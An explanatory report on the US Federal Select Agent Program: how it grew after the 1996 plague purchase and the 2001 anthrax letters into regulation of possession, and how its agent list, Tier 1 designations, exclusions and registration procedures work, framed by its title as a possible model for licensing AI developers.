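# The Select Agent Program: Federal Regulation of Pathogen Laboratories Since 2001 and Its Use as a Model for Licensing AI Developers

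## How the anthrax letters turned a shipping rule into control of possession

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold some of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). They keep a list of select agents, the legal term for organisms and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. With some exemptions, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must first register with the government, and holding one without registration is a crime.

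These rules apply equally to private companies and government institutes, which makes the program a possible model for licensing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The program took its present form in the months after someone mailed anthrax to newsrooms and senators in the autumn of 2001. Before that, a much weaker rule covered only shipping.

### Pathogen laboratories and biosafety levels

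A pathogen laboratory grows, stores and studies organisms that cause disease. Some laboratories do this to develop vaccines and drugs, others to find out what has infected a patient. A few supply microbes to researchers, such as the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit near Washington that was founded in 1925 and mails out freeze-dried specimens. Its catalogue listed tens of thousands of them, according to *Germ Library's Inventory Is Making Detractors Queasy* (Los Angeles Times, 1998). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, wrote in the Federal Register (2002) that its new rules would cover universities, pharmaceutical manufacturers, research facilities, and federal, state and local laboratories, including those that only diagnose disease.

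Laboratories grade their containment by biosafety level (BSL), a scale from 1 to 4 set out in a manual that CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) summarizes the levels, each of which adds to the precautions of the one below. BSL-1 is for well-understood microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and scientists usually handle them on an open bench. BSL-2 is for agents that cause human disease but pose a moderate hazard. The laboratory restricts entry while work is under way, and staff do anything that might splash or create a mist inside a biosafety cabinet or similar containment. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and the building needs special engineering. BSL-4 is for exotic agents, such as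 Ebola virus, that are frequently fatal and often have no vaccine or treatment.

In 2022, 187 organizations with BSL-3 laboratories and 8 with BSL-4 laboratories were registered with the program, including federal, commercial, academic and other private operators. Each institution chooses the biosafety level for a project after assessing the organism and the planned experiments. The biosafety manual is guidance, though some agencies make it a condition of their grants. The levels mainly address accidents. A high level protects staff and neighbours from infection, but it does little to establish whether the person requesting a vial should have it.

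### The plague order and the 1996 law

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a well and tank inspector at a testing laboratory in Ohio, bought plague bacteria (*Yersinia pestis*) by mail from the American Type Culture Collection for about $300. His employer said that Harris had used its certification without permission, that the certification covered only the testing of drinking water, and that he had told colleagues he was a white supremacist, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. A telephone operator at the collection became suspicious, and the authorities intervened.

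Officers found three vials in the glove compartment of Harris's car. Tests showed that the bacteria had lost much of their potency. Federal prosecutors discovered that no federal law restricted possession of the bacteria, so they charged him with fraud for falsely claiming that the order was for his employer. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 18 months' probation, according to a Washington Post article that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

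Federal rules at the time covered how to package, label and transport infectious material but did not restrict who could receive it. They had last changed in 1980. In March 1996 CDC asked suppliers to review requests more carefully, a voluntary step described in its proposed rule, *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Infectious Agents* (1996). On April 24 Congress enacted the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Section 511 required HHS to regulate transfers within 120 days. HHS took about six months, and the rule took effect on April 15, 1997.

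CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) describes the transfer rule. Before sending or receiving a listed agent, a facility, which could be a public body, a company or an individual, had to register and show that it could handle the agent at the right biosafety level. Each shipment then needed a form naming both parties, their registration numbers, the quantity and the intended use. An official on each side, who was not supposed to be the scientist sending or receiving the agent, signed the form. The sender's official also had to check that the recipient's registration was valid and that the requester worked there. Someone in Harris's position would have needed a signature from somebody at his company. The recipient had to confirm arrival within 36 hours, and anyone who suspected that the stated purpose was false had to tell CDC at once.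 A knowing violation was a misdemeanor carrying up to a year in prison, and a lie on the form could bring five years.

When CDC designed the transfer rule, it looked at several regulatory schemes, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing of radioactive materials, and borrowed features such as inspections and registration fees. But it wanted to avoid what the proposal called an "expansive federal regulatory structure", and section 511 was about transfers. Several commenters on the draft asked whether the rule would also govern possession. CDC answered, "Possession of these agents is outside the scope of this final rule." A laboratory that had anthrax in its freezer before April 1997 did not have to do anything until it shipped some. The list had about 40 agents, according to *Congress considers greater federal oversight of labs handling select agents* in MLO, a trade magazine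 for clinical laboratories.

Officials knew about this gap well before 2001. In 1999 Representative Fred Upton opened a U.S. House hearing on weak controls over "who can possess these deadly agents, for what purposes, and under what conditions." The FBI told the House that year that federal law on the possession and threatened use of biological agents needed improvement, according to the *Testimony of J. T. Caruso, Deputy Assistant Director, Counterterrorism*. Congress did not close the gap until after the anthrax letters.

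### The letters and the missing inventory

The FBI believes that the sender mailed four letters. Those to the *New York Post* and to Tom Brokaw of NBC were postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the September 11 attacks. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, postmarked October 9, held a more potent preparation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Anthrax Letters*. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, by the Justice Department's count when it closed the case in 2010. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 11 of the 22 had inhaled the spores, including all five who died, and the other 11 had skin infections. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory.

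In October 2001 investigators had no complete list of laboratories that held anthrax. CDC's records showed only who had registered to ship or receive it since 1997. Ronald Atlas, president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that "there would still be labs you would not identify", because they might have obtained their stock before the transfer rule began. Caruso told senators on November 6 that the FBI did not believe the anthrax came from a registered laboratory, and he said of the people with the skill to make it, "It's a very, very big population" (*No Link in Mailed Anthrax to Known Government Sources*, Los Angeles Times, 2001).

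Atlas doubted that an inventory would have helped, because hundreds of laboratories held some of the strains and the material could have come from abroad. This is a fair objection to using a list to find the sender, since knowing who has anthrax does not reveal who mailed it. But the government also needs a list to know which laboratories to inspect and whose staff to check. Atlas seems to have accepted this, since MLO reports that he told a Senate subcommittee that his society supported registering every research laboratory that possessed live cultures.

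In a statement supporting a bioterrorism bill that autumn, Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote, "Today, it is perfectly legal for anyone to possess these select agents." This was a slight overstatement, because possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon was already a federal crime. But prosecutors had to prove that purpose, and Harris had insisted that he was only researching a book.

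### What the two statutes added

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 38 days after the postmark on the first anthrax letters. Section 817 of the act created two new crimes, which the MIT lawyer Jamie Lewis Keith examines in *The War on Terrorism Affects the Academy*.

One offense created by the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is knowingly possessing a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. The offense covers every agent, whether or not the government lists it, and carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the holder intended to use the agent as a weapon. In 2002 they used the act against a University of Connecticut graduate student who had allegedly failed to destroy two vials of anthrax-infected tissue during a clear-out. The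 vials had been in a freezer since the late 1960s. He avoided prosecution by agreeing to community service and monitoring.

The other crime applies only to listed agents. "Restricted persons", such as people with a felony conviction or those unlawfully in the country, may not possess, ship, transport or receive them. The maximum sentence is also ten years in prison.

Neither crime in section 817 required laboratories to identify themselves to the government. A university could still hold anthrax without telling anyone, as long as it had a good reason and its scientists were not restricted persons. The ban on restricted persons also placed no duty on employers. Keith, writing in 2004, describes universities improvising with questionnaires that researchers filled out about themselves, because private background checks could not reach most of the relevant records. Eleven days after the law was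 signed, a senator complained at a U.S. Senate hearing that people could still hold dangerous pathogens "with very few restrictions".

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 (the 2002 Act), which Bush signed on June 12 of that year, extended federal regulation from transfer to possession and use. Everyone who held a select agent had to notify the government and then register to keep it. The act made institutions responsible for keeping restricted persons away from their agents, and it gave the job of checking people to the Attorney General, who can see records that a university cannot. It also instructed the government to keep agents available for research, education and other legitimate purposes.

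The 2002 Act divided regulation by what an agent threatens. HHS, acting through CDC, regulates agents dangerous to people. The Department of Agriculture, acting through APHIS, regulates those dangerous to animals and plants, with comparable powers under a part of the act called the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act. Both departments regulate organisms that sicken both people and livestock, such as the anthrax bacterium. The FBI does the checks on individuals for the Attorney General. HHS's inspector general, whose office handles civil fines, issued the department's final rule jointly with CDC.

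The regulations took longer than the statutes. Both departments began with interim rules, which bound laboratories while the agencies were still considering public comments. HHS's interim rule replaced the old transfer rule.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 18, 2001 | Postmark on the letters to the *New York Post* and NBC | Council on Foreign Relations |
| October 9, 2001 | Postmark on the letters to Senators Daschle and Leahy | Council on Foreign Relations |
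| October 26, 2001 | Bush signs the USA PATRIOT Act | Keith |
| June 12, 2002 | Bush signs the 2002 Act | Keith |
| September 10 and October 8, 2002 | Deadlines for holders to notify HHS and the Agriculture Department | *New Select Agent Documents* |
| December 13, 2002 | Both departments publish interim rules | Federal Register, Federal Register |
| February 7 and 11, 2003 | The HHS rule takes effect, then the Agriculture Department's | Federal Select Agent Program, Federal Register |
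| March 18, 2005 | Both departments publish final rules | HHS, Federal Register |

### Ordinary law, binding on private laboratories

Congress passed both statutes quickly and after an attack, but through the ordinary legislative process, and the program does not depend on a president declaring or renewing an emergency. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) names the 2002 Act as the law it implements. The crimes in section 817 also had no expiry date. Within the PATRIOT Act, Congress set an expiry date, December 31, 2005, only for most of the surveillance title.

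Unlike most federal oversight of biology, the program also does not depend on grants. NIH's safety guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material apply to institutions that take NIH money for such research. Other federal policies apply through the terms of a grant or contract, and the penalty for ignoring them is usually loss of funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that privately funded research generally falls outside these policies, and that the program is the only federal oversight of laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties. A company funded entirely by investors must therefore register before it may keep a vial of anthrax, but it need not register if it works only on pathogens that are not on the list.

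## The list that decides which pathogens and toxins are covered

Every other duty in the program depends on the list. A laboratory that keeps a listed agent must put its staff through FBI checks, admit inspectors and report accidents, but none of this applies to its work with an unlisted pathogen, even a lethal one. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample need not register if it secures the material, destroys it and reports the find.

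The current list, *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025), has 63 entries. CDC alone regulates 36, including Ebola virus and the poison ricin. APHIS alone regulates 13 that threaten animals, such as African swine fever virus, and six that threaten plants. Both agencies regulate the other eight, called "overlap" agents. Nine of the 63 entries are toxins, and the rest are viruses, bacteria and a few plant pathogens of other kinds.

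### Criteria and reviews

Under the 2002 Act, HHS must list the agents that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. It must consider how exposure affects human health, how contagious the agent is, how it reaches people, and whether drugs and vaccines work against it. It may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. The U.S. Code also requires HHS to consult scientific experts, including some with pediatric expertise.

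The decision to list an agent is a judgment, because Congress did not set a score or a cutoff. In *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2024), HHS breaks the criteria into more specific factors, such as the share of patients who die, how stable the agent is in air, how easily someone could produce it, and how hard it would be to clean up.

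The Agriculture Department uses a similar test for agents that threaten animals, plants and the products made from them. *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (Federal Register, 2024) explains the criteria. In the 2018 Farm Bill, Congress added one that is not in HHS's statute. The department must consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. HHS could consider this under its power to add criteria, but it does not have to.

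Regulators consider more than how deadly a disease is when they decide what belongs on the list. African horse sickness kills many of the horses it infects, and when the Agriculture Department proposed removing the virus, a commenter objected that no vaccine was available in the United States. The department removed it anyway because insects have to carry the virus from horse to horse, which would make it a poor weapon, and because vaccines exist abroad. HHS declined to add four hantaviruses because they seldom pass between people and are difficult to grow in a laboratory. It was less clear about H2N2 influenza, the type behind the 1957 pandemic. When a commenter asked why the list omits H2N2, HHS replied that it weighs specific criteria in consultation with experts and would keep reviewing the list, but did not explain why this virus falls short.

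Both departments must review and republish the list at least every two years, but the latest review took much longer. The departments asked for public comments in March 2020, and HHS's advisory committee last met to discuss them that December. They did not publish proposed rules until January 2024, and the changes took effect on January 16, 2025. The Agriculture Department notes that it began the review within two years of finishing the previous one, though it did not finish within that time. The agencies can act faster, as HHS did when it added a new kind of coronavirus to the list during this review.

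### Toxins below the limit

The rules apply to any quantity of a living agent because it can multiply. Toxins cannot, and scientists routinely use small amounts of some of them, so HHS exempts each toxin from the registration rules up to a set amount. The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins, 100 for staphylococcal enterotoxins, 200 for the listed conotoxins (from cone snails), 500 for saxitoxin and tetrodotoxin, 1,000 for ricin and abrin, and 10,000 for T-2 toxin and diacetoxyscirpenol, which come from moulds.

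The limit applies to each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project), treating physician or veterinarian, or commercial manufacturer or distributor. A university with several research groups can therefore hold more than the limit in total without registering. Even below the limit, anyone who transfers the toxin must record who is receiving it and what legitimate need they claim, and must report suspicious activity to CDC. HHS can inspect those records without notice.

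The conotoxin limit was 100 milligrams until January 2025. HHS doubled it after the Department of Homeland Security modeled an attack and estimated that conotoxins are about as lethal as other toxins with much higher limits. Only four registered entities were working with conotoxins at the time, so the change mainly matters to laboratories that might now start working with them.

### Tier 1 and Executive Order 13546

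For its first decade the program put the smallpox virus and a fungus that attacks soybeans in the same class. President Barack Obama changed this with Executive Order 13546, signed in July 2010, a few months after the Justice Department closed the anthrax case with the conclusion that the sender had worked in an Army laboratory. The order called for laboratories to secure agents in proportion to the risk of misuse, theft, loss and accidental release, without needlessly hampering legitimate work. It directed the departments to identify the agents that posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, with the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. It also directed them to consider shortening the list, and it created a panel of federal experts to advise them.

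This top group is called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold a Tier 1 agent need tighter physical security, an occupational health program and extra checks on the people with access. The departments named 13 Tier 1 agents in October 2012, and there are now 15.

| Group | Entries on the list | Tier 1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | Smallpox virus (variola major) and its milder form (variola minor); Ebola viruses; Marburg virus; the bacteria that cause plague and tularemia; a *Bacillus cereus* variant that causes an anthrax-like disease; botulinum neurotoxins; the bacteria that make them |
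| People and animals | 8 | The bacteria that cause anthrax, glanders and melioidosis; Nipah virus |
| Animals | 13 | Foot-and-mouth disease virus; rinderpest virus |
| Plants | 6 | None |

Nipah virus was added to Tier 1 in January 2025 over the objections of nine of the ten people who commented on the proposal. Eight of them argued that HHS had not explained why Nipah deserved Tier 1 status more than other listed viruses in the highest risk group. HHS answered that the virus passes between people, can infect at a low dose, kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of patients and often leaves survivors with lasting neurological damage. These are good reasons to take Nipah seriously, but HHS didn't really make the comparison the commenters had asked for.

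In the same rule, HHS agreed that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin do not meet the executive order's standard for Tier 1, because the organism itself does not normally cause disease. HHS kept them in Tier 1 anyway because laboratories and inspectors would otherwise have to apply one set of rules to the bacteria and another to the toxin.

According to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, 119 of the 230 registered entities, or 52 percent, were registered for Tier 1 agents at the end of 2024. The share was 56 percent among entities that deal mainly with CDC and 30 percent among those that deal mainly with APHIS. The overall share has averaged about half since 2015. Tier 1 agents make up fewer than a quarter of the entries on the list but bring extra security duties to more than half of the registered entities. Nipah virus's promotion to Tier 1 should not raise the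 share, since all eight entities registered for the virus already held another Tier 1 agent.

### Exclusions, and a death in Chicago

Researchers often work with weakened strains that cannot cause the full disease. HHS can exclude such a strain, or a toxin that someone has made less potent, from the rules. Any individual or institution can request an exclusion by writing to HHS with supporting scientific information. HHS then decides whether the strain or modified toxin poses a severe threat to public health and safety, and replies in writing. An exclusion takes effect as soon as HHS notifies the applicant, and the program publishes it on its website. A rejected applicant can ask HHS to reconsider by setting out the facts and reasoning that show the decision was wrong, and HHS must reply with written reasons. The regulation sets no deadline for either decision.

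An excluded strain becomes a select agent again if anyone manipulates it in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, and the laboratory then needs a registration to keep it.

HHS has written a few exclusions into the regulation itself, including one for clade II monkeypox virus, the milder of the two main types. These apply only if the holder can show that the material is the excluded type. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, the available tests did not distinguish the types, so samples of unknown type counted as select agents. Weakened strains can also stay on the list. The Pasteur strain of the anthrax bacterium, for example, is weakened but has its own entry outside Tier 1, and it stayed there after both departments asked the public in 2020 whether to remove it.

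In September 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a strain of the bacterium excluded from the list. CDC reported in 2011 that the strain had a defect in taking up iron and that it knew of no earlier laboratory infection or human death from the strain. Tests after Casadaban's death showed that he had hereditary hemochromatosis, which makes the body store too much iron. CDC suggested that the excess iron may have made up for the strain's weakness. Investigators also learned that he had not always worn gloves.

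The decision to exclude the strain was a judgment about danger to the public, not a finding that it was harmless to everyone who might handle it. The infection did not spread to anyone else. The usual biosafety guidance still applied to the work, but the program had no power to inspect it. According to the 2024 annual report, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since the program began in 2003. Casadaban's death does not contradict this, because the strain that killed him was legally not a select agent.

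### Taking *Brucella* off the list

Removing an agent from the list has a much wider effect than excluding one strain. On January 16, 2025, the departments removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, pigs, sheep and goats and can pass to people. These were the three agents most often registered by entities under CDC's lead. As of July 2024, 112 of the 236 registered entities were approved for at least one of them.

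HHS's three main reasons were that brucellosis seldom kills people, rarely spreads from one person to another, and can be treated with antibiotics. The Agriculture Department added that an attacker would struggle to start a large outbreak in livestock, because infection takes a high concentration of the bacteria and modern farming limits spread between herds. All 37 comments to HHS on the question supported removal. The Agriculture Department received two objections. One came from a person who wanted to wait for a better vaccine and cited a foreign incident in which, the commenter claimed, vaccinating cattle had exposed more than 300 veterinary workers to the bacteria and several had died.

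Laboratories already in the program save very little. HHS expected only the three entities registered solely for *Brucella* to leave, and the other 109 to amend their paperwork and stay. Laboratories that had stayed out should save more. HHS estimated that a first registration takes a biosafety officer 12 hours a week for eight months, or about $29,000 in wages, which a laboratory that wants to work only on *Brucella* no longer has to spend.

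The Agriculture Department expected the main benefit to come from research. It wrote that the rules had effectively prohibited vaccine trials in which scientists house vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones, and limited studies in large animals. Few couriers would carry *Brucella* samples, so many laboratories could not afford shipping and shared fewer strains.

These are forecasts, and some of the department's argument is hard to reconcile with the registration figures. It claimed that very few laboratories could afford the facilities that listing required for studying *Brucella*, yet nearly half of all registered entities held approval for it. Many of these may only have kept reference strains for diagnosis. Federal guidance also still recommends BSL-3 containment for *Brucella*, so a laboratory without such a facility would need to build or borrow one even after delisting. HHS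 acknowledged that delisting could make theft, loss or misuse more likely, and said it could not measure the added risk in advance but expected it to be minimal.

### Names and sequences

A list of names works well for organisms that people collect from nature or order from a catalogue, as Larry Wayne Harris did when he ordered plague bacteria. It works less well when scientists build a genome from synthetic DNA or alter an existing organism, because the result may be dangerous without matching any name on the list.

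The regulations cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory cannot avoid registering by synthesizing the virus instead of buying it. They also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, but it isn't obvious how much an organism can be altered before it no longer counts as the listed agent. An organism that is dangerous for a new reason and isn't derived from a listed agent is not covered until the government adds it to the list.

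One proposed remedy is to define select agents by their genetic sequence, so that a regulator could tell from a genome whether it belongs to an agent that needs control. A National Research Council committee examined this idea in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). It concluded that scientists could not predict traits such as the ability to cause disease or to spread from sequence alone with the certainty that regulation requires, and would not be able to in the foreseeable future. This is partly because these traits depend on the host as well as the microbe, as the Chicago death illustrates. Select agent status also reflects facts that are not in the genome, such as whether a vaccine exists.

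The committee did think that regulators could compare a new genome with those of known select agents and decide whether it is close enough to count as one of them. This would give laboratories and DNA suppliers a clearer boundary than a species name does. It would still depend on a list, because someone has to decide first which organisms to compare against. The committee also described a "yellow flag" system, in which certain sequences would prompt a closer look without triggering regulation.

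SARS-CoV, the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, has been a select agent since 2012, but SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, is not on the list. On November 17, 2021, HHS listed combinations of the two, called chimeric viruses, that are made by deliberately altering SARS-CoV-2 to include genetic material for SARS-CoV's virulence factors, the features that help it cause disease. HHS confirmed the listing in a final rule in March 2023. The entry defines these viruses by the source of their genetic material and how they were made, so it covers viruses that nobody has made yet. But it covers only one combination, and HHS had to recognize the danger of that combination before it could write the entry.

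During the latest review, one commenter told HHS that a list was no longer adequate for engineered and unknown threats and urged it to move to a tiered program based on risk. HHS replied that the 2002 Act requires it to maintain a list, though it might consider additional tiers at the next review. Another commenter asked HHS to consider overseeing the genetic material, whole or partial, from which someone could create a select agent, an issue that overlaps with the screening of DNA orders. HHS agreed that creating dangerous agents synthetically is becoming easier and promised to study the risk further. Congress would have to change the law before HHS could abandon the list, but HHS can already add more entries that describe a kind of organism instead of naming one, as the entry for chimeric coronaviruses does.

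## Registration and approval of the work

Suppose a small biotechnology company wants to develop a treatment for botulism and needs five milligrams of botulinum neurotoxin for its tests. That is above the one-milligram limit, so the company must first apply for a certificate of registration.

### The application

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the company fills in APHIS/CDC Form 1, which covers the facility, the agents, the people who will have access, and what work is planned and where. CDC alone regulates botulinum neurotoxin, so the company sends the form there. If it also wanted the anthrax bacterium, which both agencies regulate, it could apply to either, but both departments would have to agree to the certificate.

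HHS estimated in 2002 that the registration form would take less than four hours for one project leader working with one agent. Most of the effort goes into meeting the conditions for a certificate, which probably explains why HHS recently estimated that a first registration takes eight months of part-time work.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments* sets out several of these conditions. The company must designate a Responsible Official, who answers to the government for the company's compliance. The official must pass the FBI records check, know the regulations and have enough authority to make colleagues follow them. The official must also have each laboratory with select agents inspected every year and ensure that the company corrects any problems.

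HHS recommended in 2002 that the official be a biosafety officer or senior manager, and preferably not someone who works with the agents. Several institutions wanted to divide the job, for example between the official and the scientist who runs the laboratory. HHS refused, writing in the Federal Register (2005) that compliance would be better if one position were responsible. The official can delegate tasks, and an approved alternate can take over when the official is unavailable. If the official leaves, the company must tell the government immediately, and it can keep its agents only if it appoints a successor who has passed the check.

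The FBI also checks the company itself and the people who control it. For a business, this means anyone who owns at least half of it or its voting stock, and anyone who manages its select agents or the staff who use them. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from this check, but their Responsible Officials and laboratory staff must still be checked.

### Three plans and an inspection

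The company must also write a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan. The security plan starts from an assessment of the site, and its protections must match the danger of the agent and its intended use. Some commenters wanted HHS to give detailed instructions, arguing that laboratories would otherwise disagree about what counts as adequate security. Others thought HHS's interim rule was already too prescriptive. It required laboratories to lock freezers or keep them in view of approved staff, even if the whole room was secure. HHS dropped that wording, and the final rule requires only that laboratories secure freezers and other containers against unauthorized access, for example with card readers or lock boxes.

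The company has to consider the CDC and NIH biosafety manual when writing its biosafety plan. The incident response plan sets out what staff will do if something goes wrong. A company that already has an emergency plan under workplace safety law can adapt that plan.

This flexibility suits a program that regulates both smallpox and potato diseases, but it leaves applicants uncertain. Some commenters pointed out that laboratories would not know the full cost of the rules until CDC had reviewed their plans.

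After reviewing the application, the program sends inspectors to confirm what the company wrote and check that it complies with the regulations. In 2024 the program carried out five inspections mainly for new registrations. Once the company meets every requirement, it receives its certificate and can acquire the toxin.

### What the certificate allows

A certificate covers named agents, specific activities and one physical location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings. HHS originally limited the location to a single mailing address. Universities complained that every building on a campus might have its own address, and one commenter proposed a circle 25 miles across. In 2005 HHS settled on a less precise test, which allows a site as large as the Responsible Official can properly oversee.

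The company must follow the rules for every agent on its certificate, including those it does not have in stock. Once it registers for botulinum neurotoxin, it must comply even if it holds less than the one-milligram limit that would otherwise exempt it.

HHS does not use registration to judge whether research is worth doing. When a commenter asked it to promise that federal agencies would not use registration data to evaluate research proposals, HHS answered that the regulations contain no provisions for judging scientific merit. Inspectors check whether a company developing a botulism treatment, for example, can handle the toxin safely and keep it secure.

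The company must get approval before it changes anything the certificate covers. In 2005 HHS agreed to stop requiring approval for every change in a laboratory's protocols, because scientists argued that protocols often change without affecting safety or the purpose of the work. Changes to the purpose itself still need approval. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, not counting routine updates that its computer system handles automatically. Of these, 551 modified a scientist's approved work objectives or the documents attached to them, 126 added objectives and 117 removed them. Another 47 changed a room or suite, and 46 changed the Responsible Official.

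Registered entities averaged about four amendments each. When HHS wrote the rules in 2002, it expected two a year, at an hour each. A certificate lasts three years, but laboratories have to return to the program much more often than that.

Some commenters asked HHS to extend the certificate's term to five years, but HHS kept the three-year limit, in line with other laboratory certification schemes. The program approved 21 renewals in 2024, far fewer than a third of its registered entities, so renewals probably bunch in certain years.

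### Approval for each shipment

The company still needs permission to receive its toxin. It submits a transfer request with the supplier, and the program checks its records to confirm that both are allowed to take part. An authorization is valid for 30 days. Under the 1997 transfer rule, officials at the two institutions did most of this checking.

A commenter asked HHS to answer transfer requests within one or two business days. HHS said any time limit was impractical because the answer depends on the records of the people and institutions involved. It also declined to regulate how select agents are shipped. Several commenters worried that couriers did not have to register or undergo an FBI check, and that labels on packages could help a thief find select agents. HHS replied that these concerns were outside the scope of its rule and that other federal laws on shipping hazardous materials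 gave enough protection.

The program approved 231 transfers in 2024, down from 463 in 2015. Laboratories cancelled 47 of the 2024 transfers before shipping. The sender does not always have to be registered, and in 75 of the approved transfers an unregistered entity sent material to a registered one. Of these, 53 were imports, and in the other 22 a laboratory had found the agent in a diagnostic specimen.

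### Restricted experiments

Three kinds of experiment need separate approval, even if the laboratory is already registered for the agent. Scientists need approval to deliberately make a select agent resistant to a drug if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. For plant pathogens, this rule also covers resistance to other chemicals. Scientists also need approval to make DNA that contains the genes for an extremely potent toxin, meaning one that kills half of test animals at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Only botulinum neurotoxin currently meets that definition. Finally, they need approval to make the chimeric coronaviruses described in the previous section, from either SARS-CoV-2 or the original SARS virus.

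The botulism company would need this approval to produce the toxin with engineered bacteria instead of buying it. It would also need approval to keep the resulting product.

In 2024 the program received and approved two requests that met the definition of a restricted experiment, both for engineered versions of botulinum neurotoxin. Two cases are too few to show how strictly it judges these experiments. The program also approved 126 new work objectives that year, which shows that it reviews most work through registrations and amendments.

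HHS considered a wider category when it wrote the first rules. In 2002 it warned that laboratory work could make a microbe more dangerous than anything on the list, and asked for comments on whether to cover experiments that increase virulence, change how an agent spreads or allow it to infect new species. It also suggested that Responsible Officials might have to report any manipulation that significantly increased a microbe's risk, even by accident, and stop the work until HHS gave advice. Apart from the chimeric coronaviruses, the current categories do not cover experiments simply because they could make an agent more virulent or contagious.

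### Diagnostic laboratories and licensed products

A hospital laboratory cannot foresee a patient with plague and apply for a certificate in advance, so Congress exempted laboratories that encounter select agents only in samples sent for diagnosis, verification or proficiency testing. In proficiency testing, a sponsor sends laboratories known samples to check their accuracy. Congress rejected a broader exemption for diagnostic laboratories, and those that keep select agents for reference must register, according to CDC's *Notice of OMB Approval of Data Collection* (2002).

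Under the 2005 rule, an unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent has seven days to transfer or destroy it. HHS also required the laboratory to secure the material in the meantime, after commenters pointed out that the interim rule did not. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows 90 days for samples used in proficiency testing.

State health officials and others objected that destroying samples could destroy evidence. If terrorists tried to start an outbreak and failed, investigators might later need the samples to understand what had happened. HHS answered that a laboratory with a legitimate reason to keep an agent could register. It also let the government permit a laboratory to keep material when public health required it, but did not extend the seven-day period.

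The program received 1,484 reports of agents found through diagnosis or verification in 2024. Only about a quarter came from unregistered laboratories. The exemption matters less to the registered laboratories that filed the rest.

Licensed medical products are also exempt. A clinic that injects an approved botulinum toxin drug does not need a certificate, and HHS agreed in 2005 that the exemption should cover off-label uses. HHS can exempt experimental products case by case.

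### Bringing in the laboratories that already had agents

In 2002 the government also had to register the laboratories that had held select agents for years. The 2002 Act gave them until September 10 to tell HHS what they had. CDC planned to send a notification form to about 190,000 facilities. CDC (2002) told each facility to appoint an official who did not personally handle select agents. That official had to take an inventory and consult the scientists before signing.

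CDC also asked facilities without select agents to return the form. Several commenters objected, and CDC acknowledged that the 2002 Act did not explicitly address the question, but argued that it needed to know which facilities might hold the agents. This seems reasonable, because if only holders had to answer, CDC could not tell a laboratory with nothing to report from one that had ignored the form.

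At least 1,653 entities reported having select agents. HHS judged that 1,167 of them held agents it regulated, alone or jointly, for non-agricultural research. It expected 817 of these to register. The other 350 did only diagnostic work and could use the exemption.

Under the interim rule of December 2002, laboratories that already held agents could keep working as long as they met a series of deadlines.

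| Date in 2003 | Requirement for existing holders |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Have a Responsible Official, safety and emergency plans, and records; accept inspections and report incidents |
| March 12 | Apply for registration; apply for checks on the entity, its owners and the Responsible Official; follow the new transfer rules |
| April 12 | Have approval for the entity, its owners and the Responsible Official; apply for checks on everyone else with access |
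| June 12 | Have approval for everyone with access; finish writing a security plan |
| September 12 | Put the security plan into practice and train staff in it |
| November 12 | Hold a certificate of registration |

HHS expected most laboratories to have some safeguards in place already. It assumed that only 52 of the 817 used inadequate safety practices and estimated that 85 percent had some system for tracking their inventory. Security varied more, especially at universities and state laboratories.

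The government was less prepared. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had just reviewed how CDC ran the old transfer program. Its report, *Homeland Security* (2002), said that CDC needed to strengthen its inspection and approval of facilities and its monitoring of shipments, both of which became more important under the new law.

The FBI then fell behind on the checks of individuals. In November 2003, five months after the original deadline for these checks, it could process about 1,200 applications a month and still had 4,600 incomplete ones, according to the Select Agent Program's *Additional Information on the Interim Final Rule* (2003). At that rate, the FBI would have needed almost four months to process them even if every applicant had supplied the missing information immediately.

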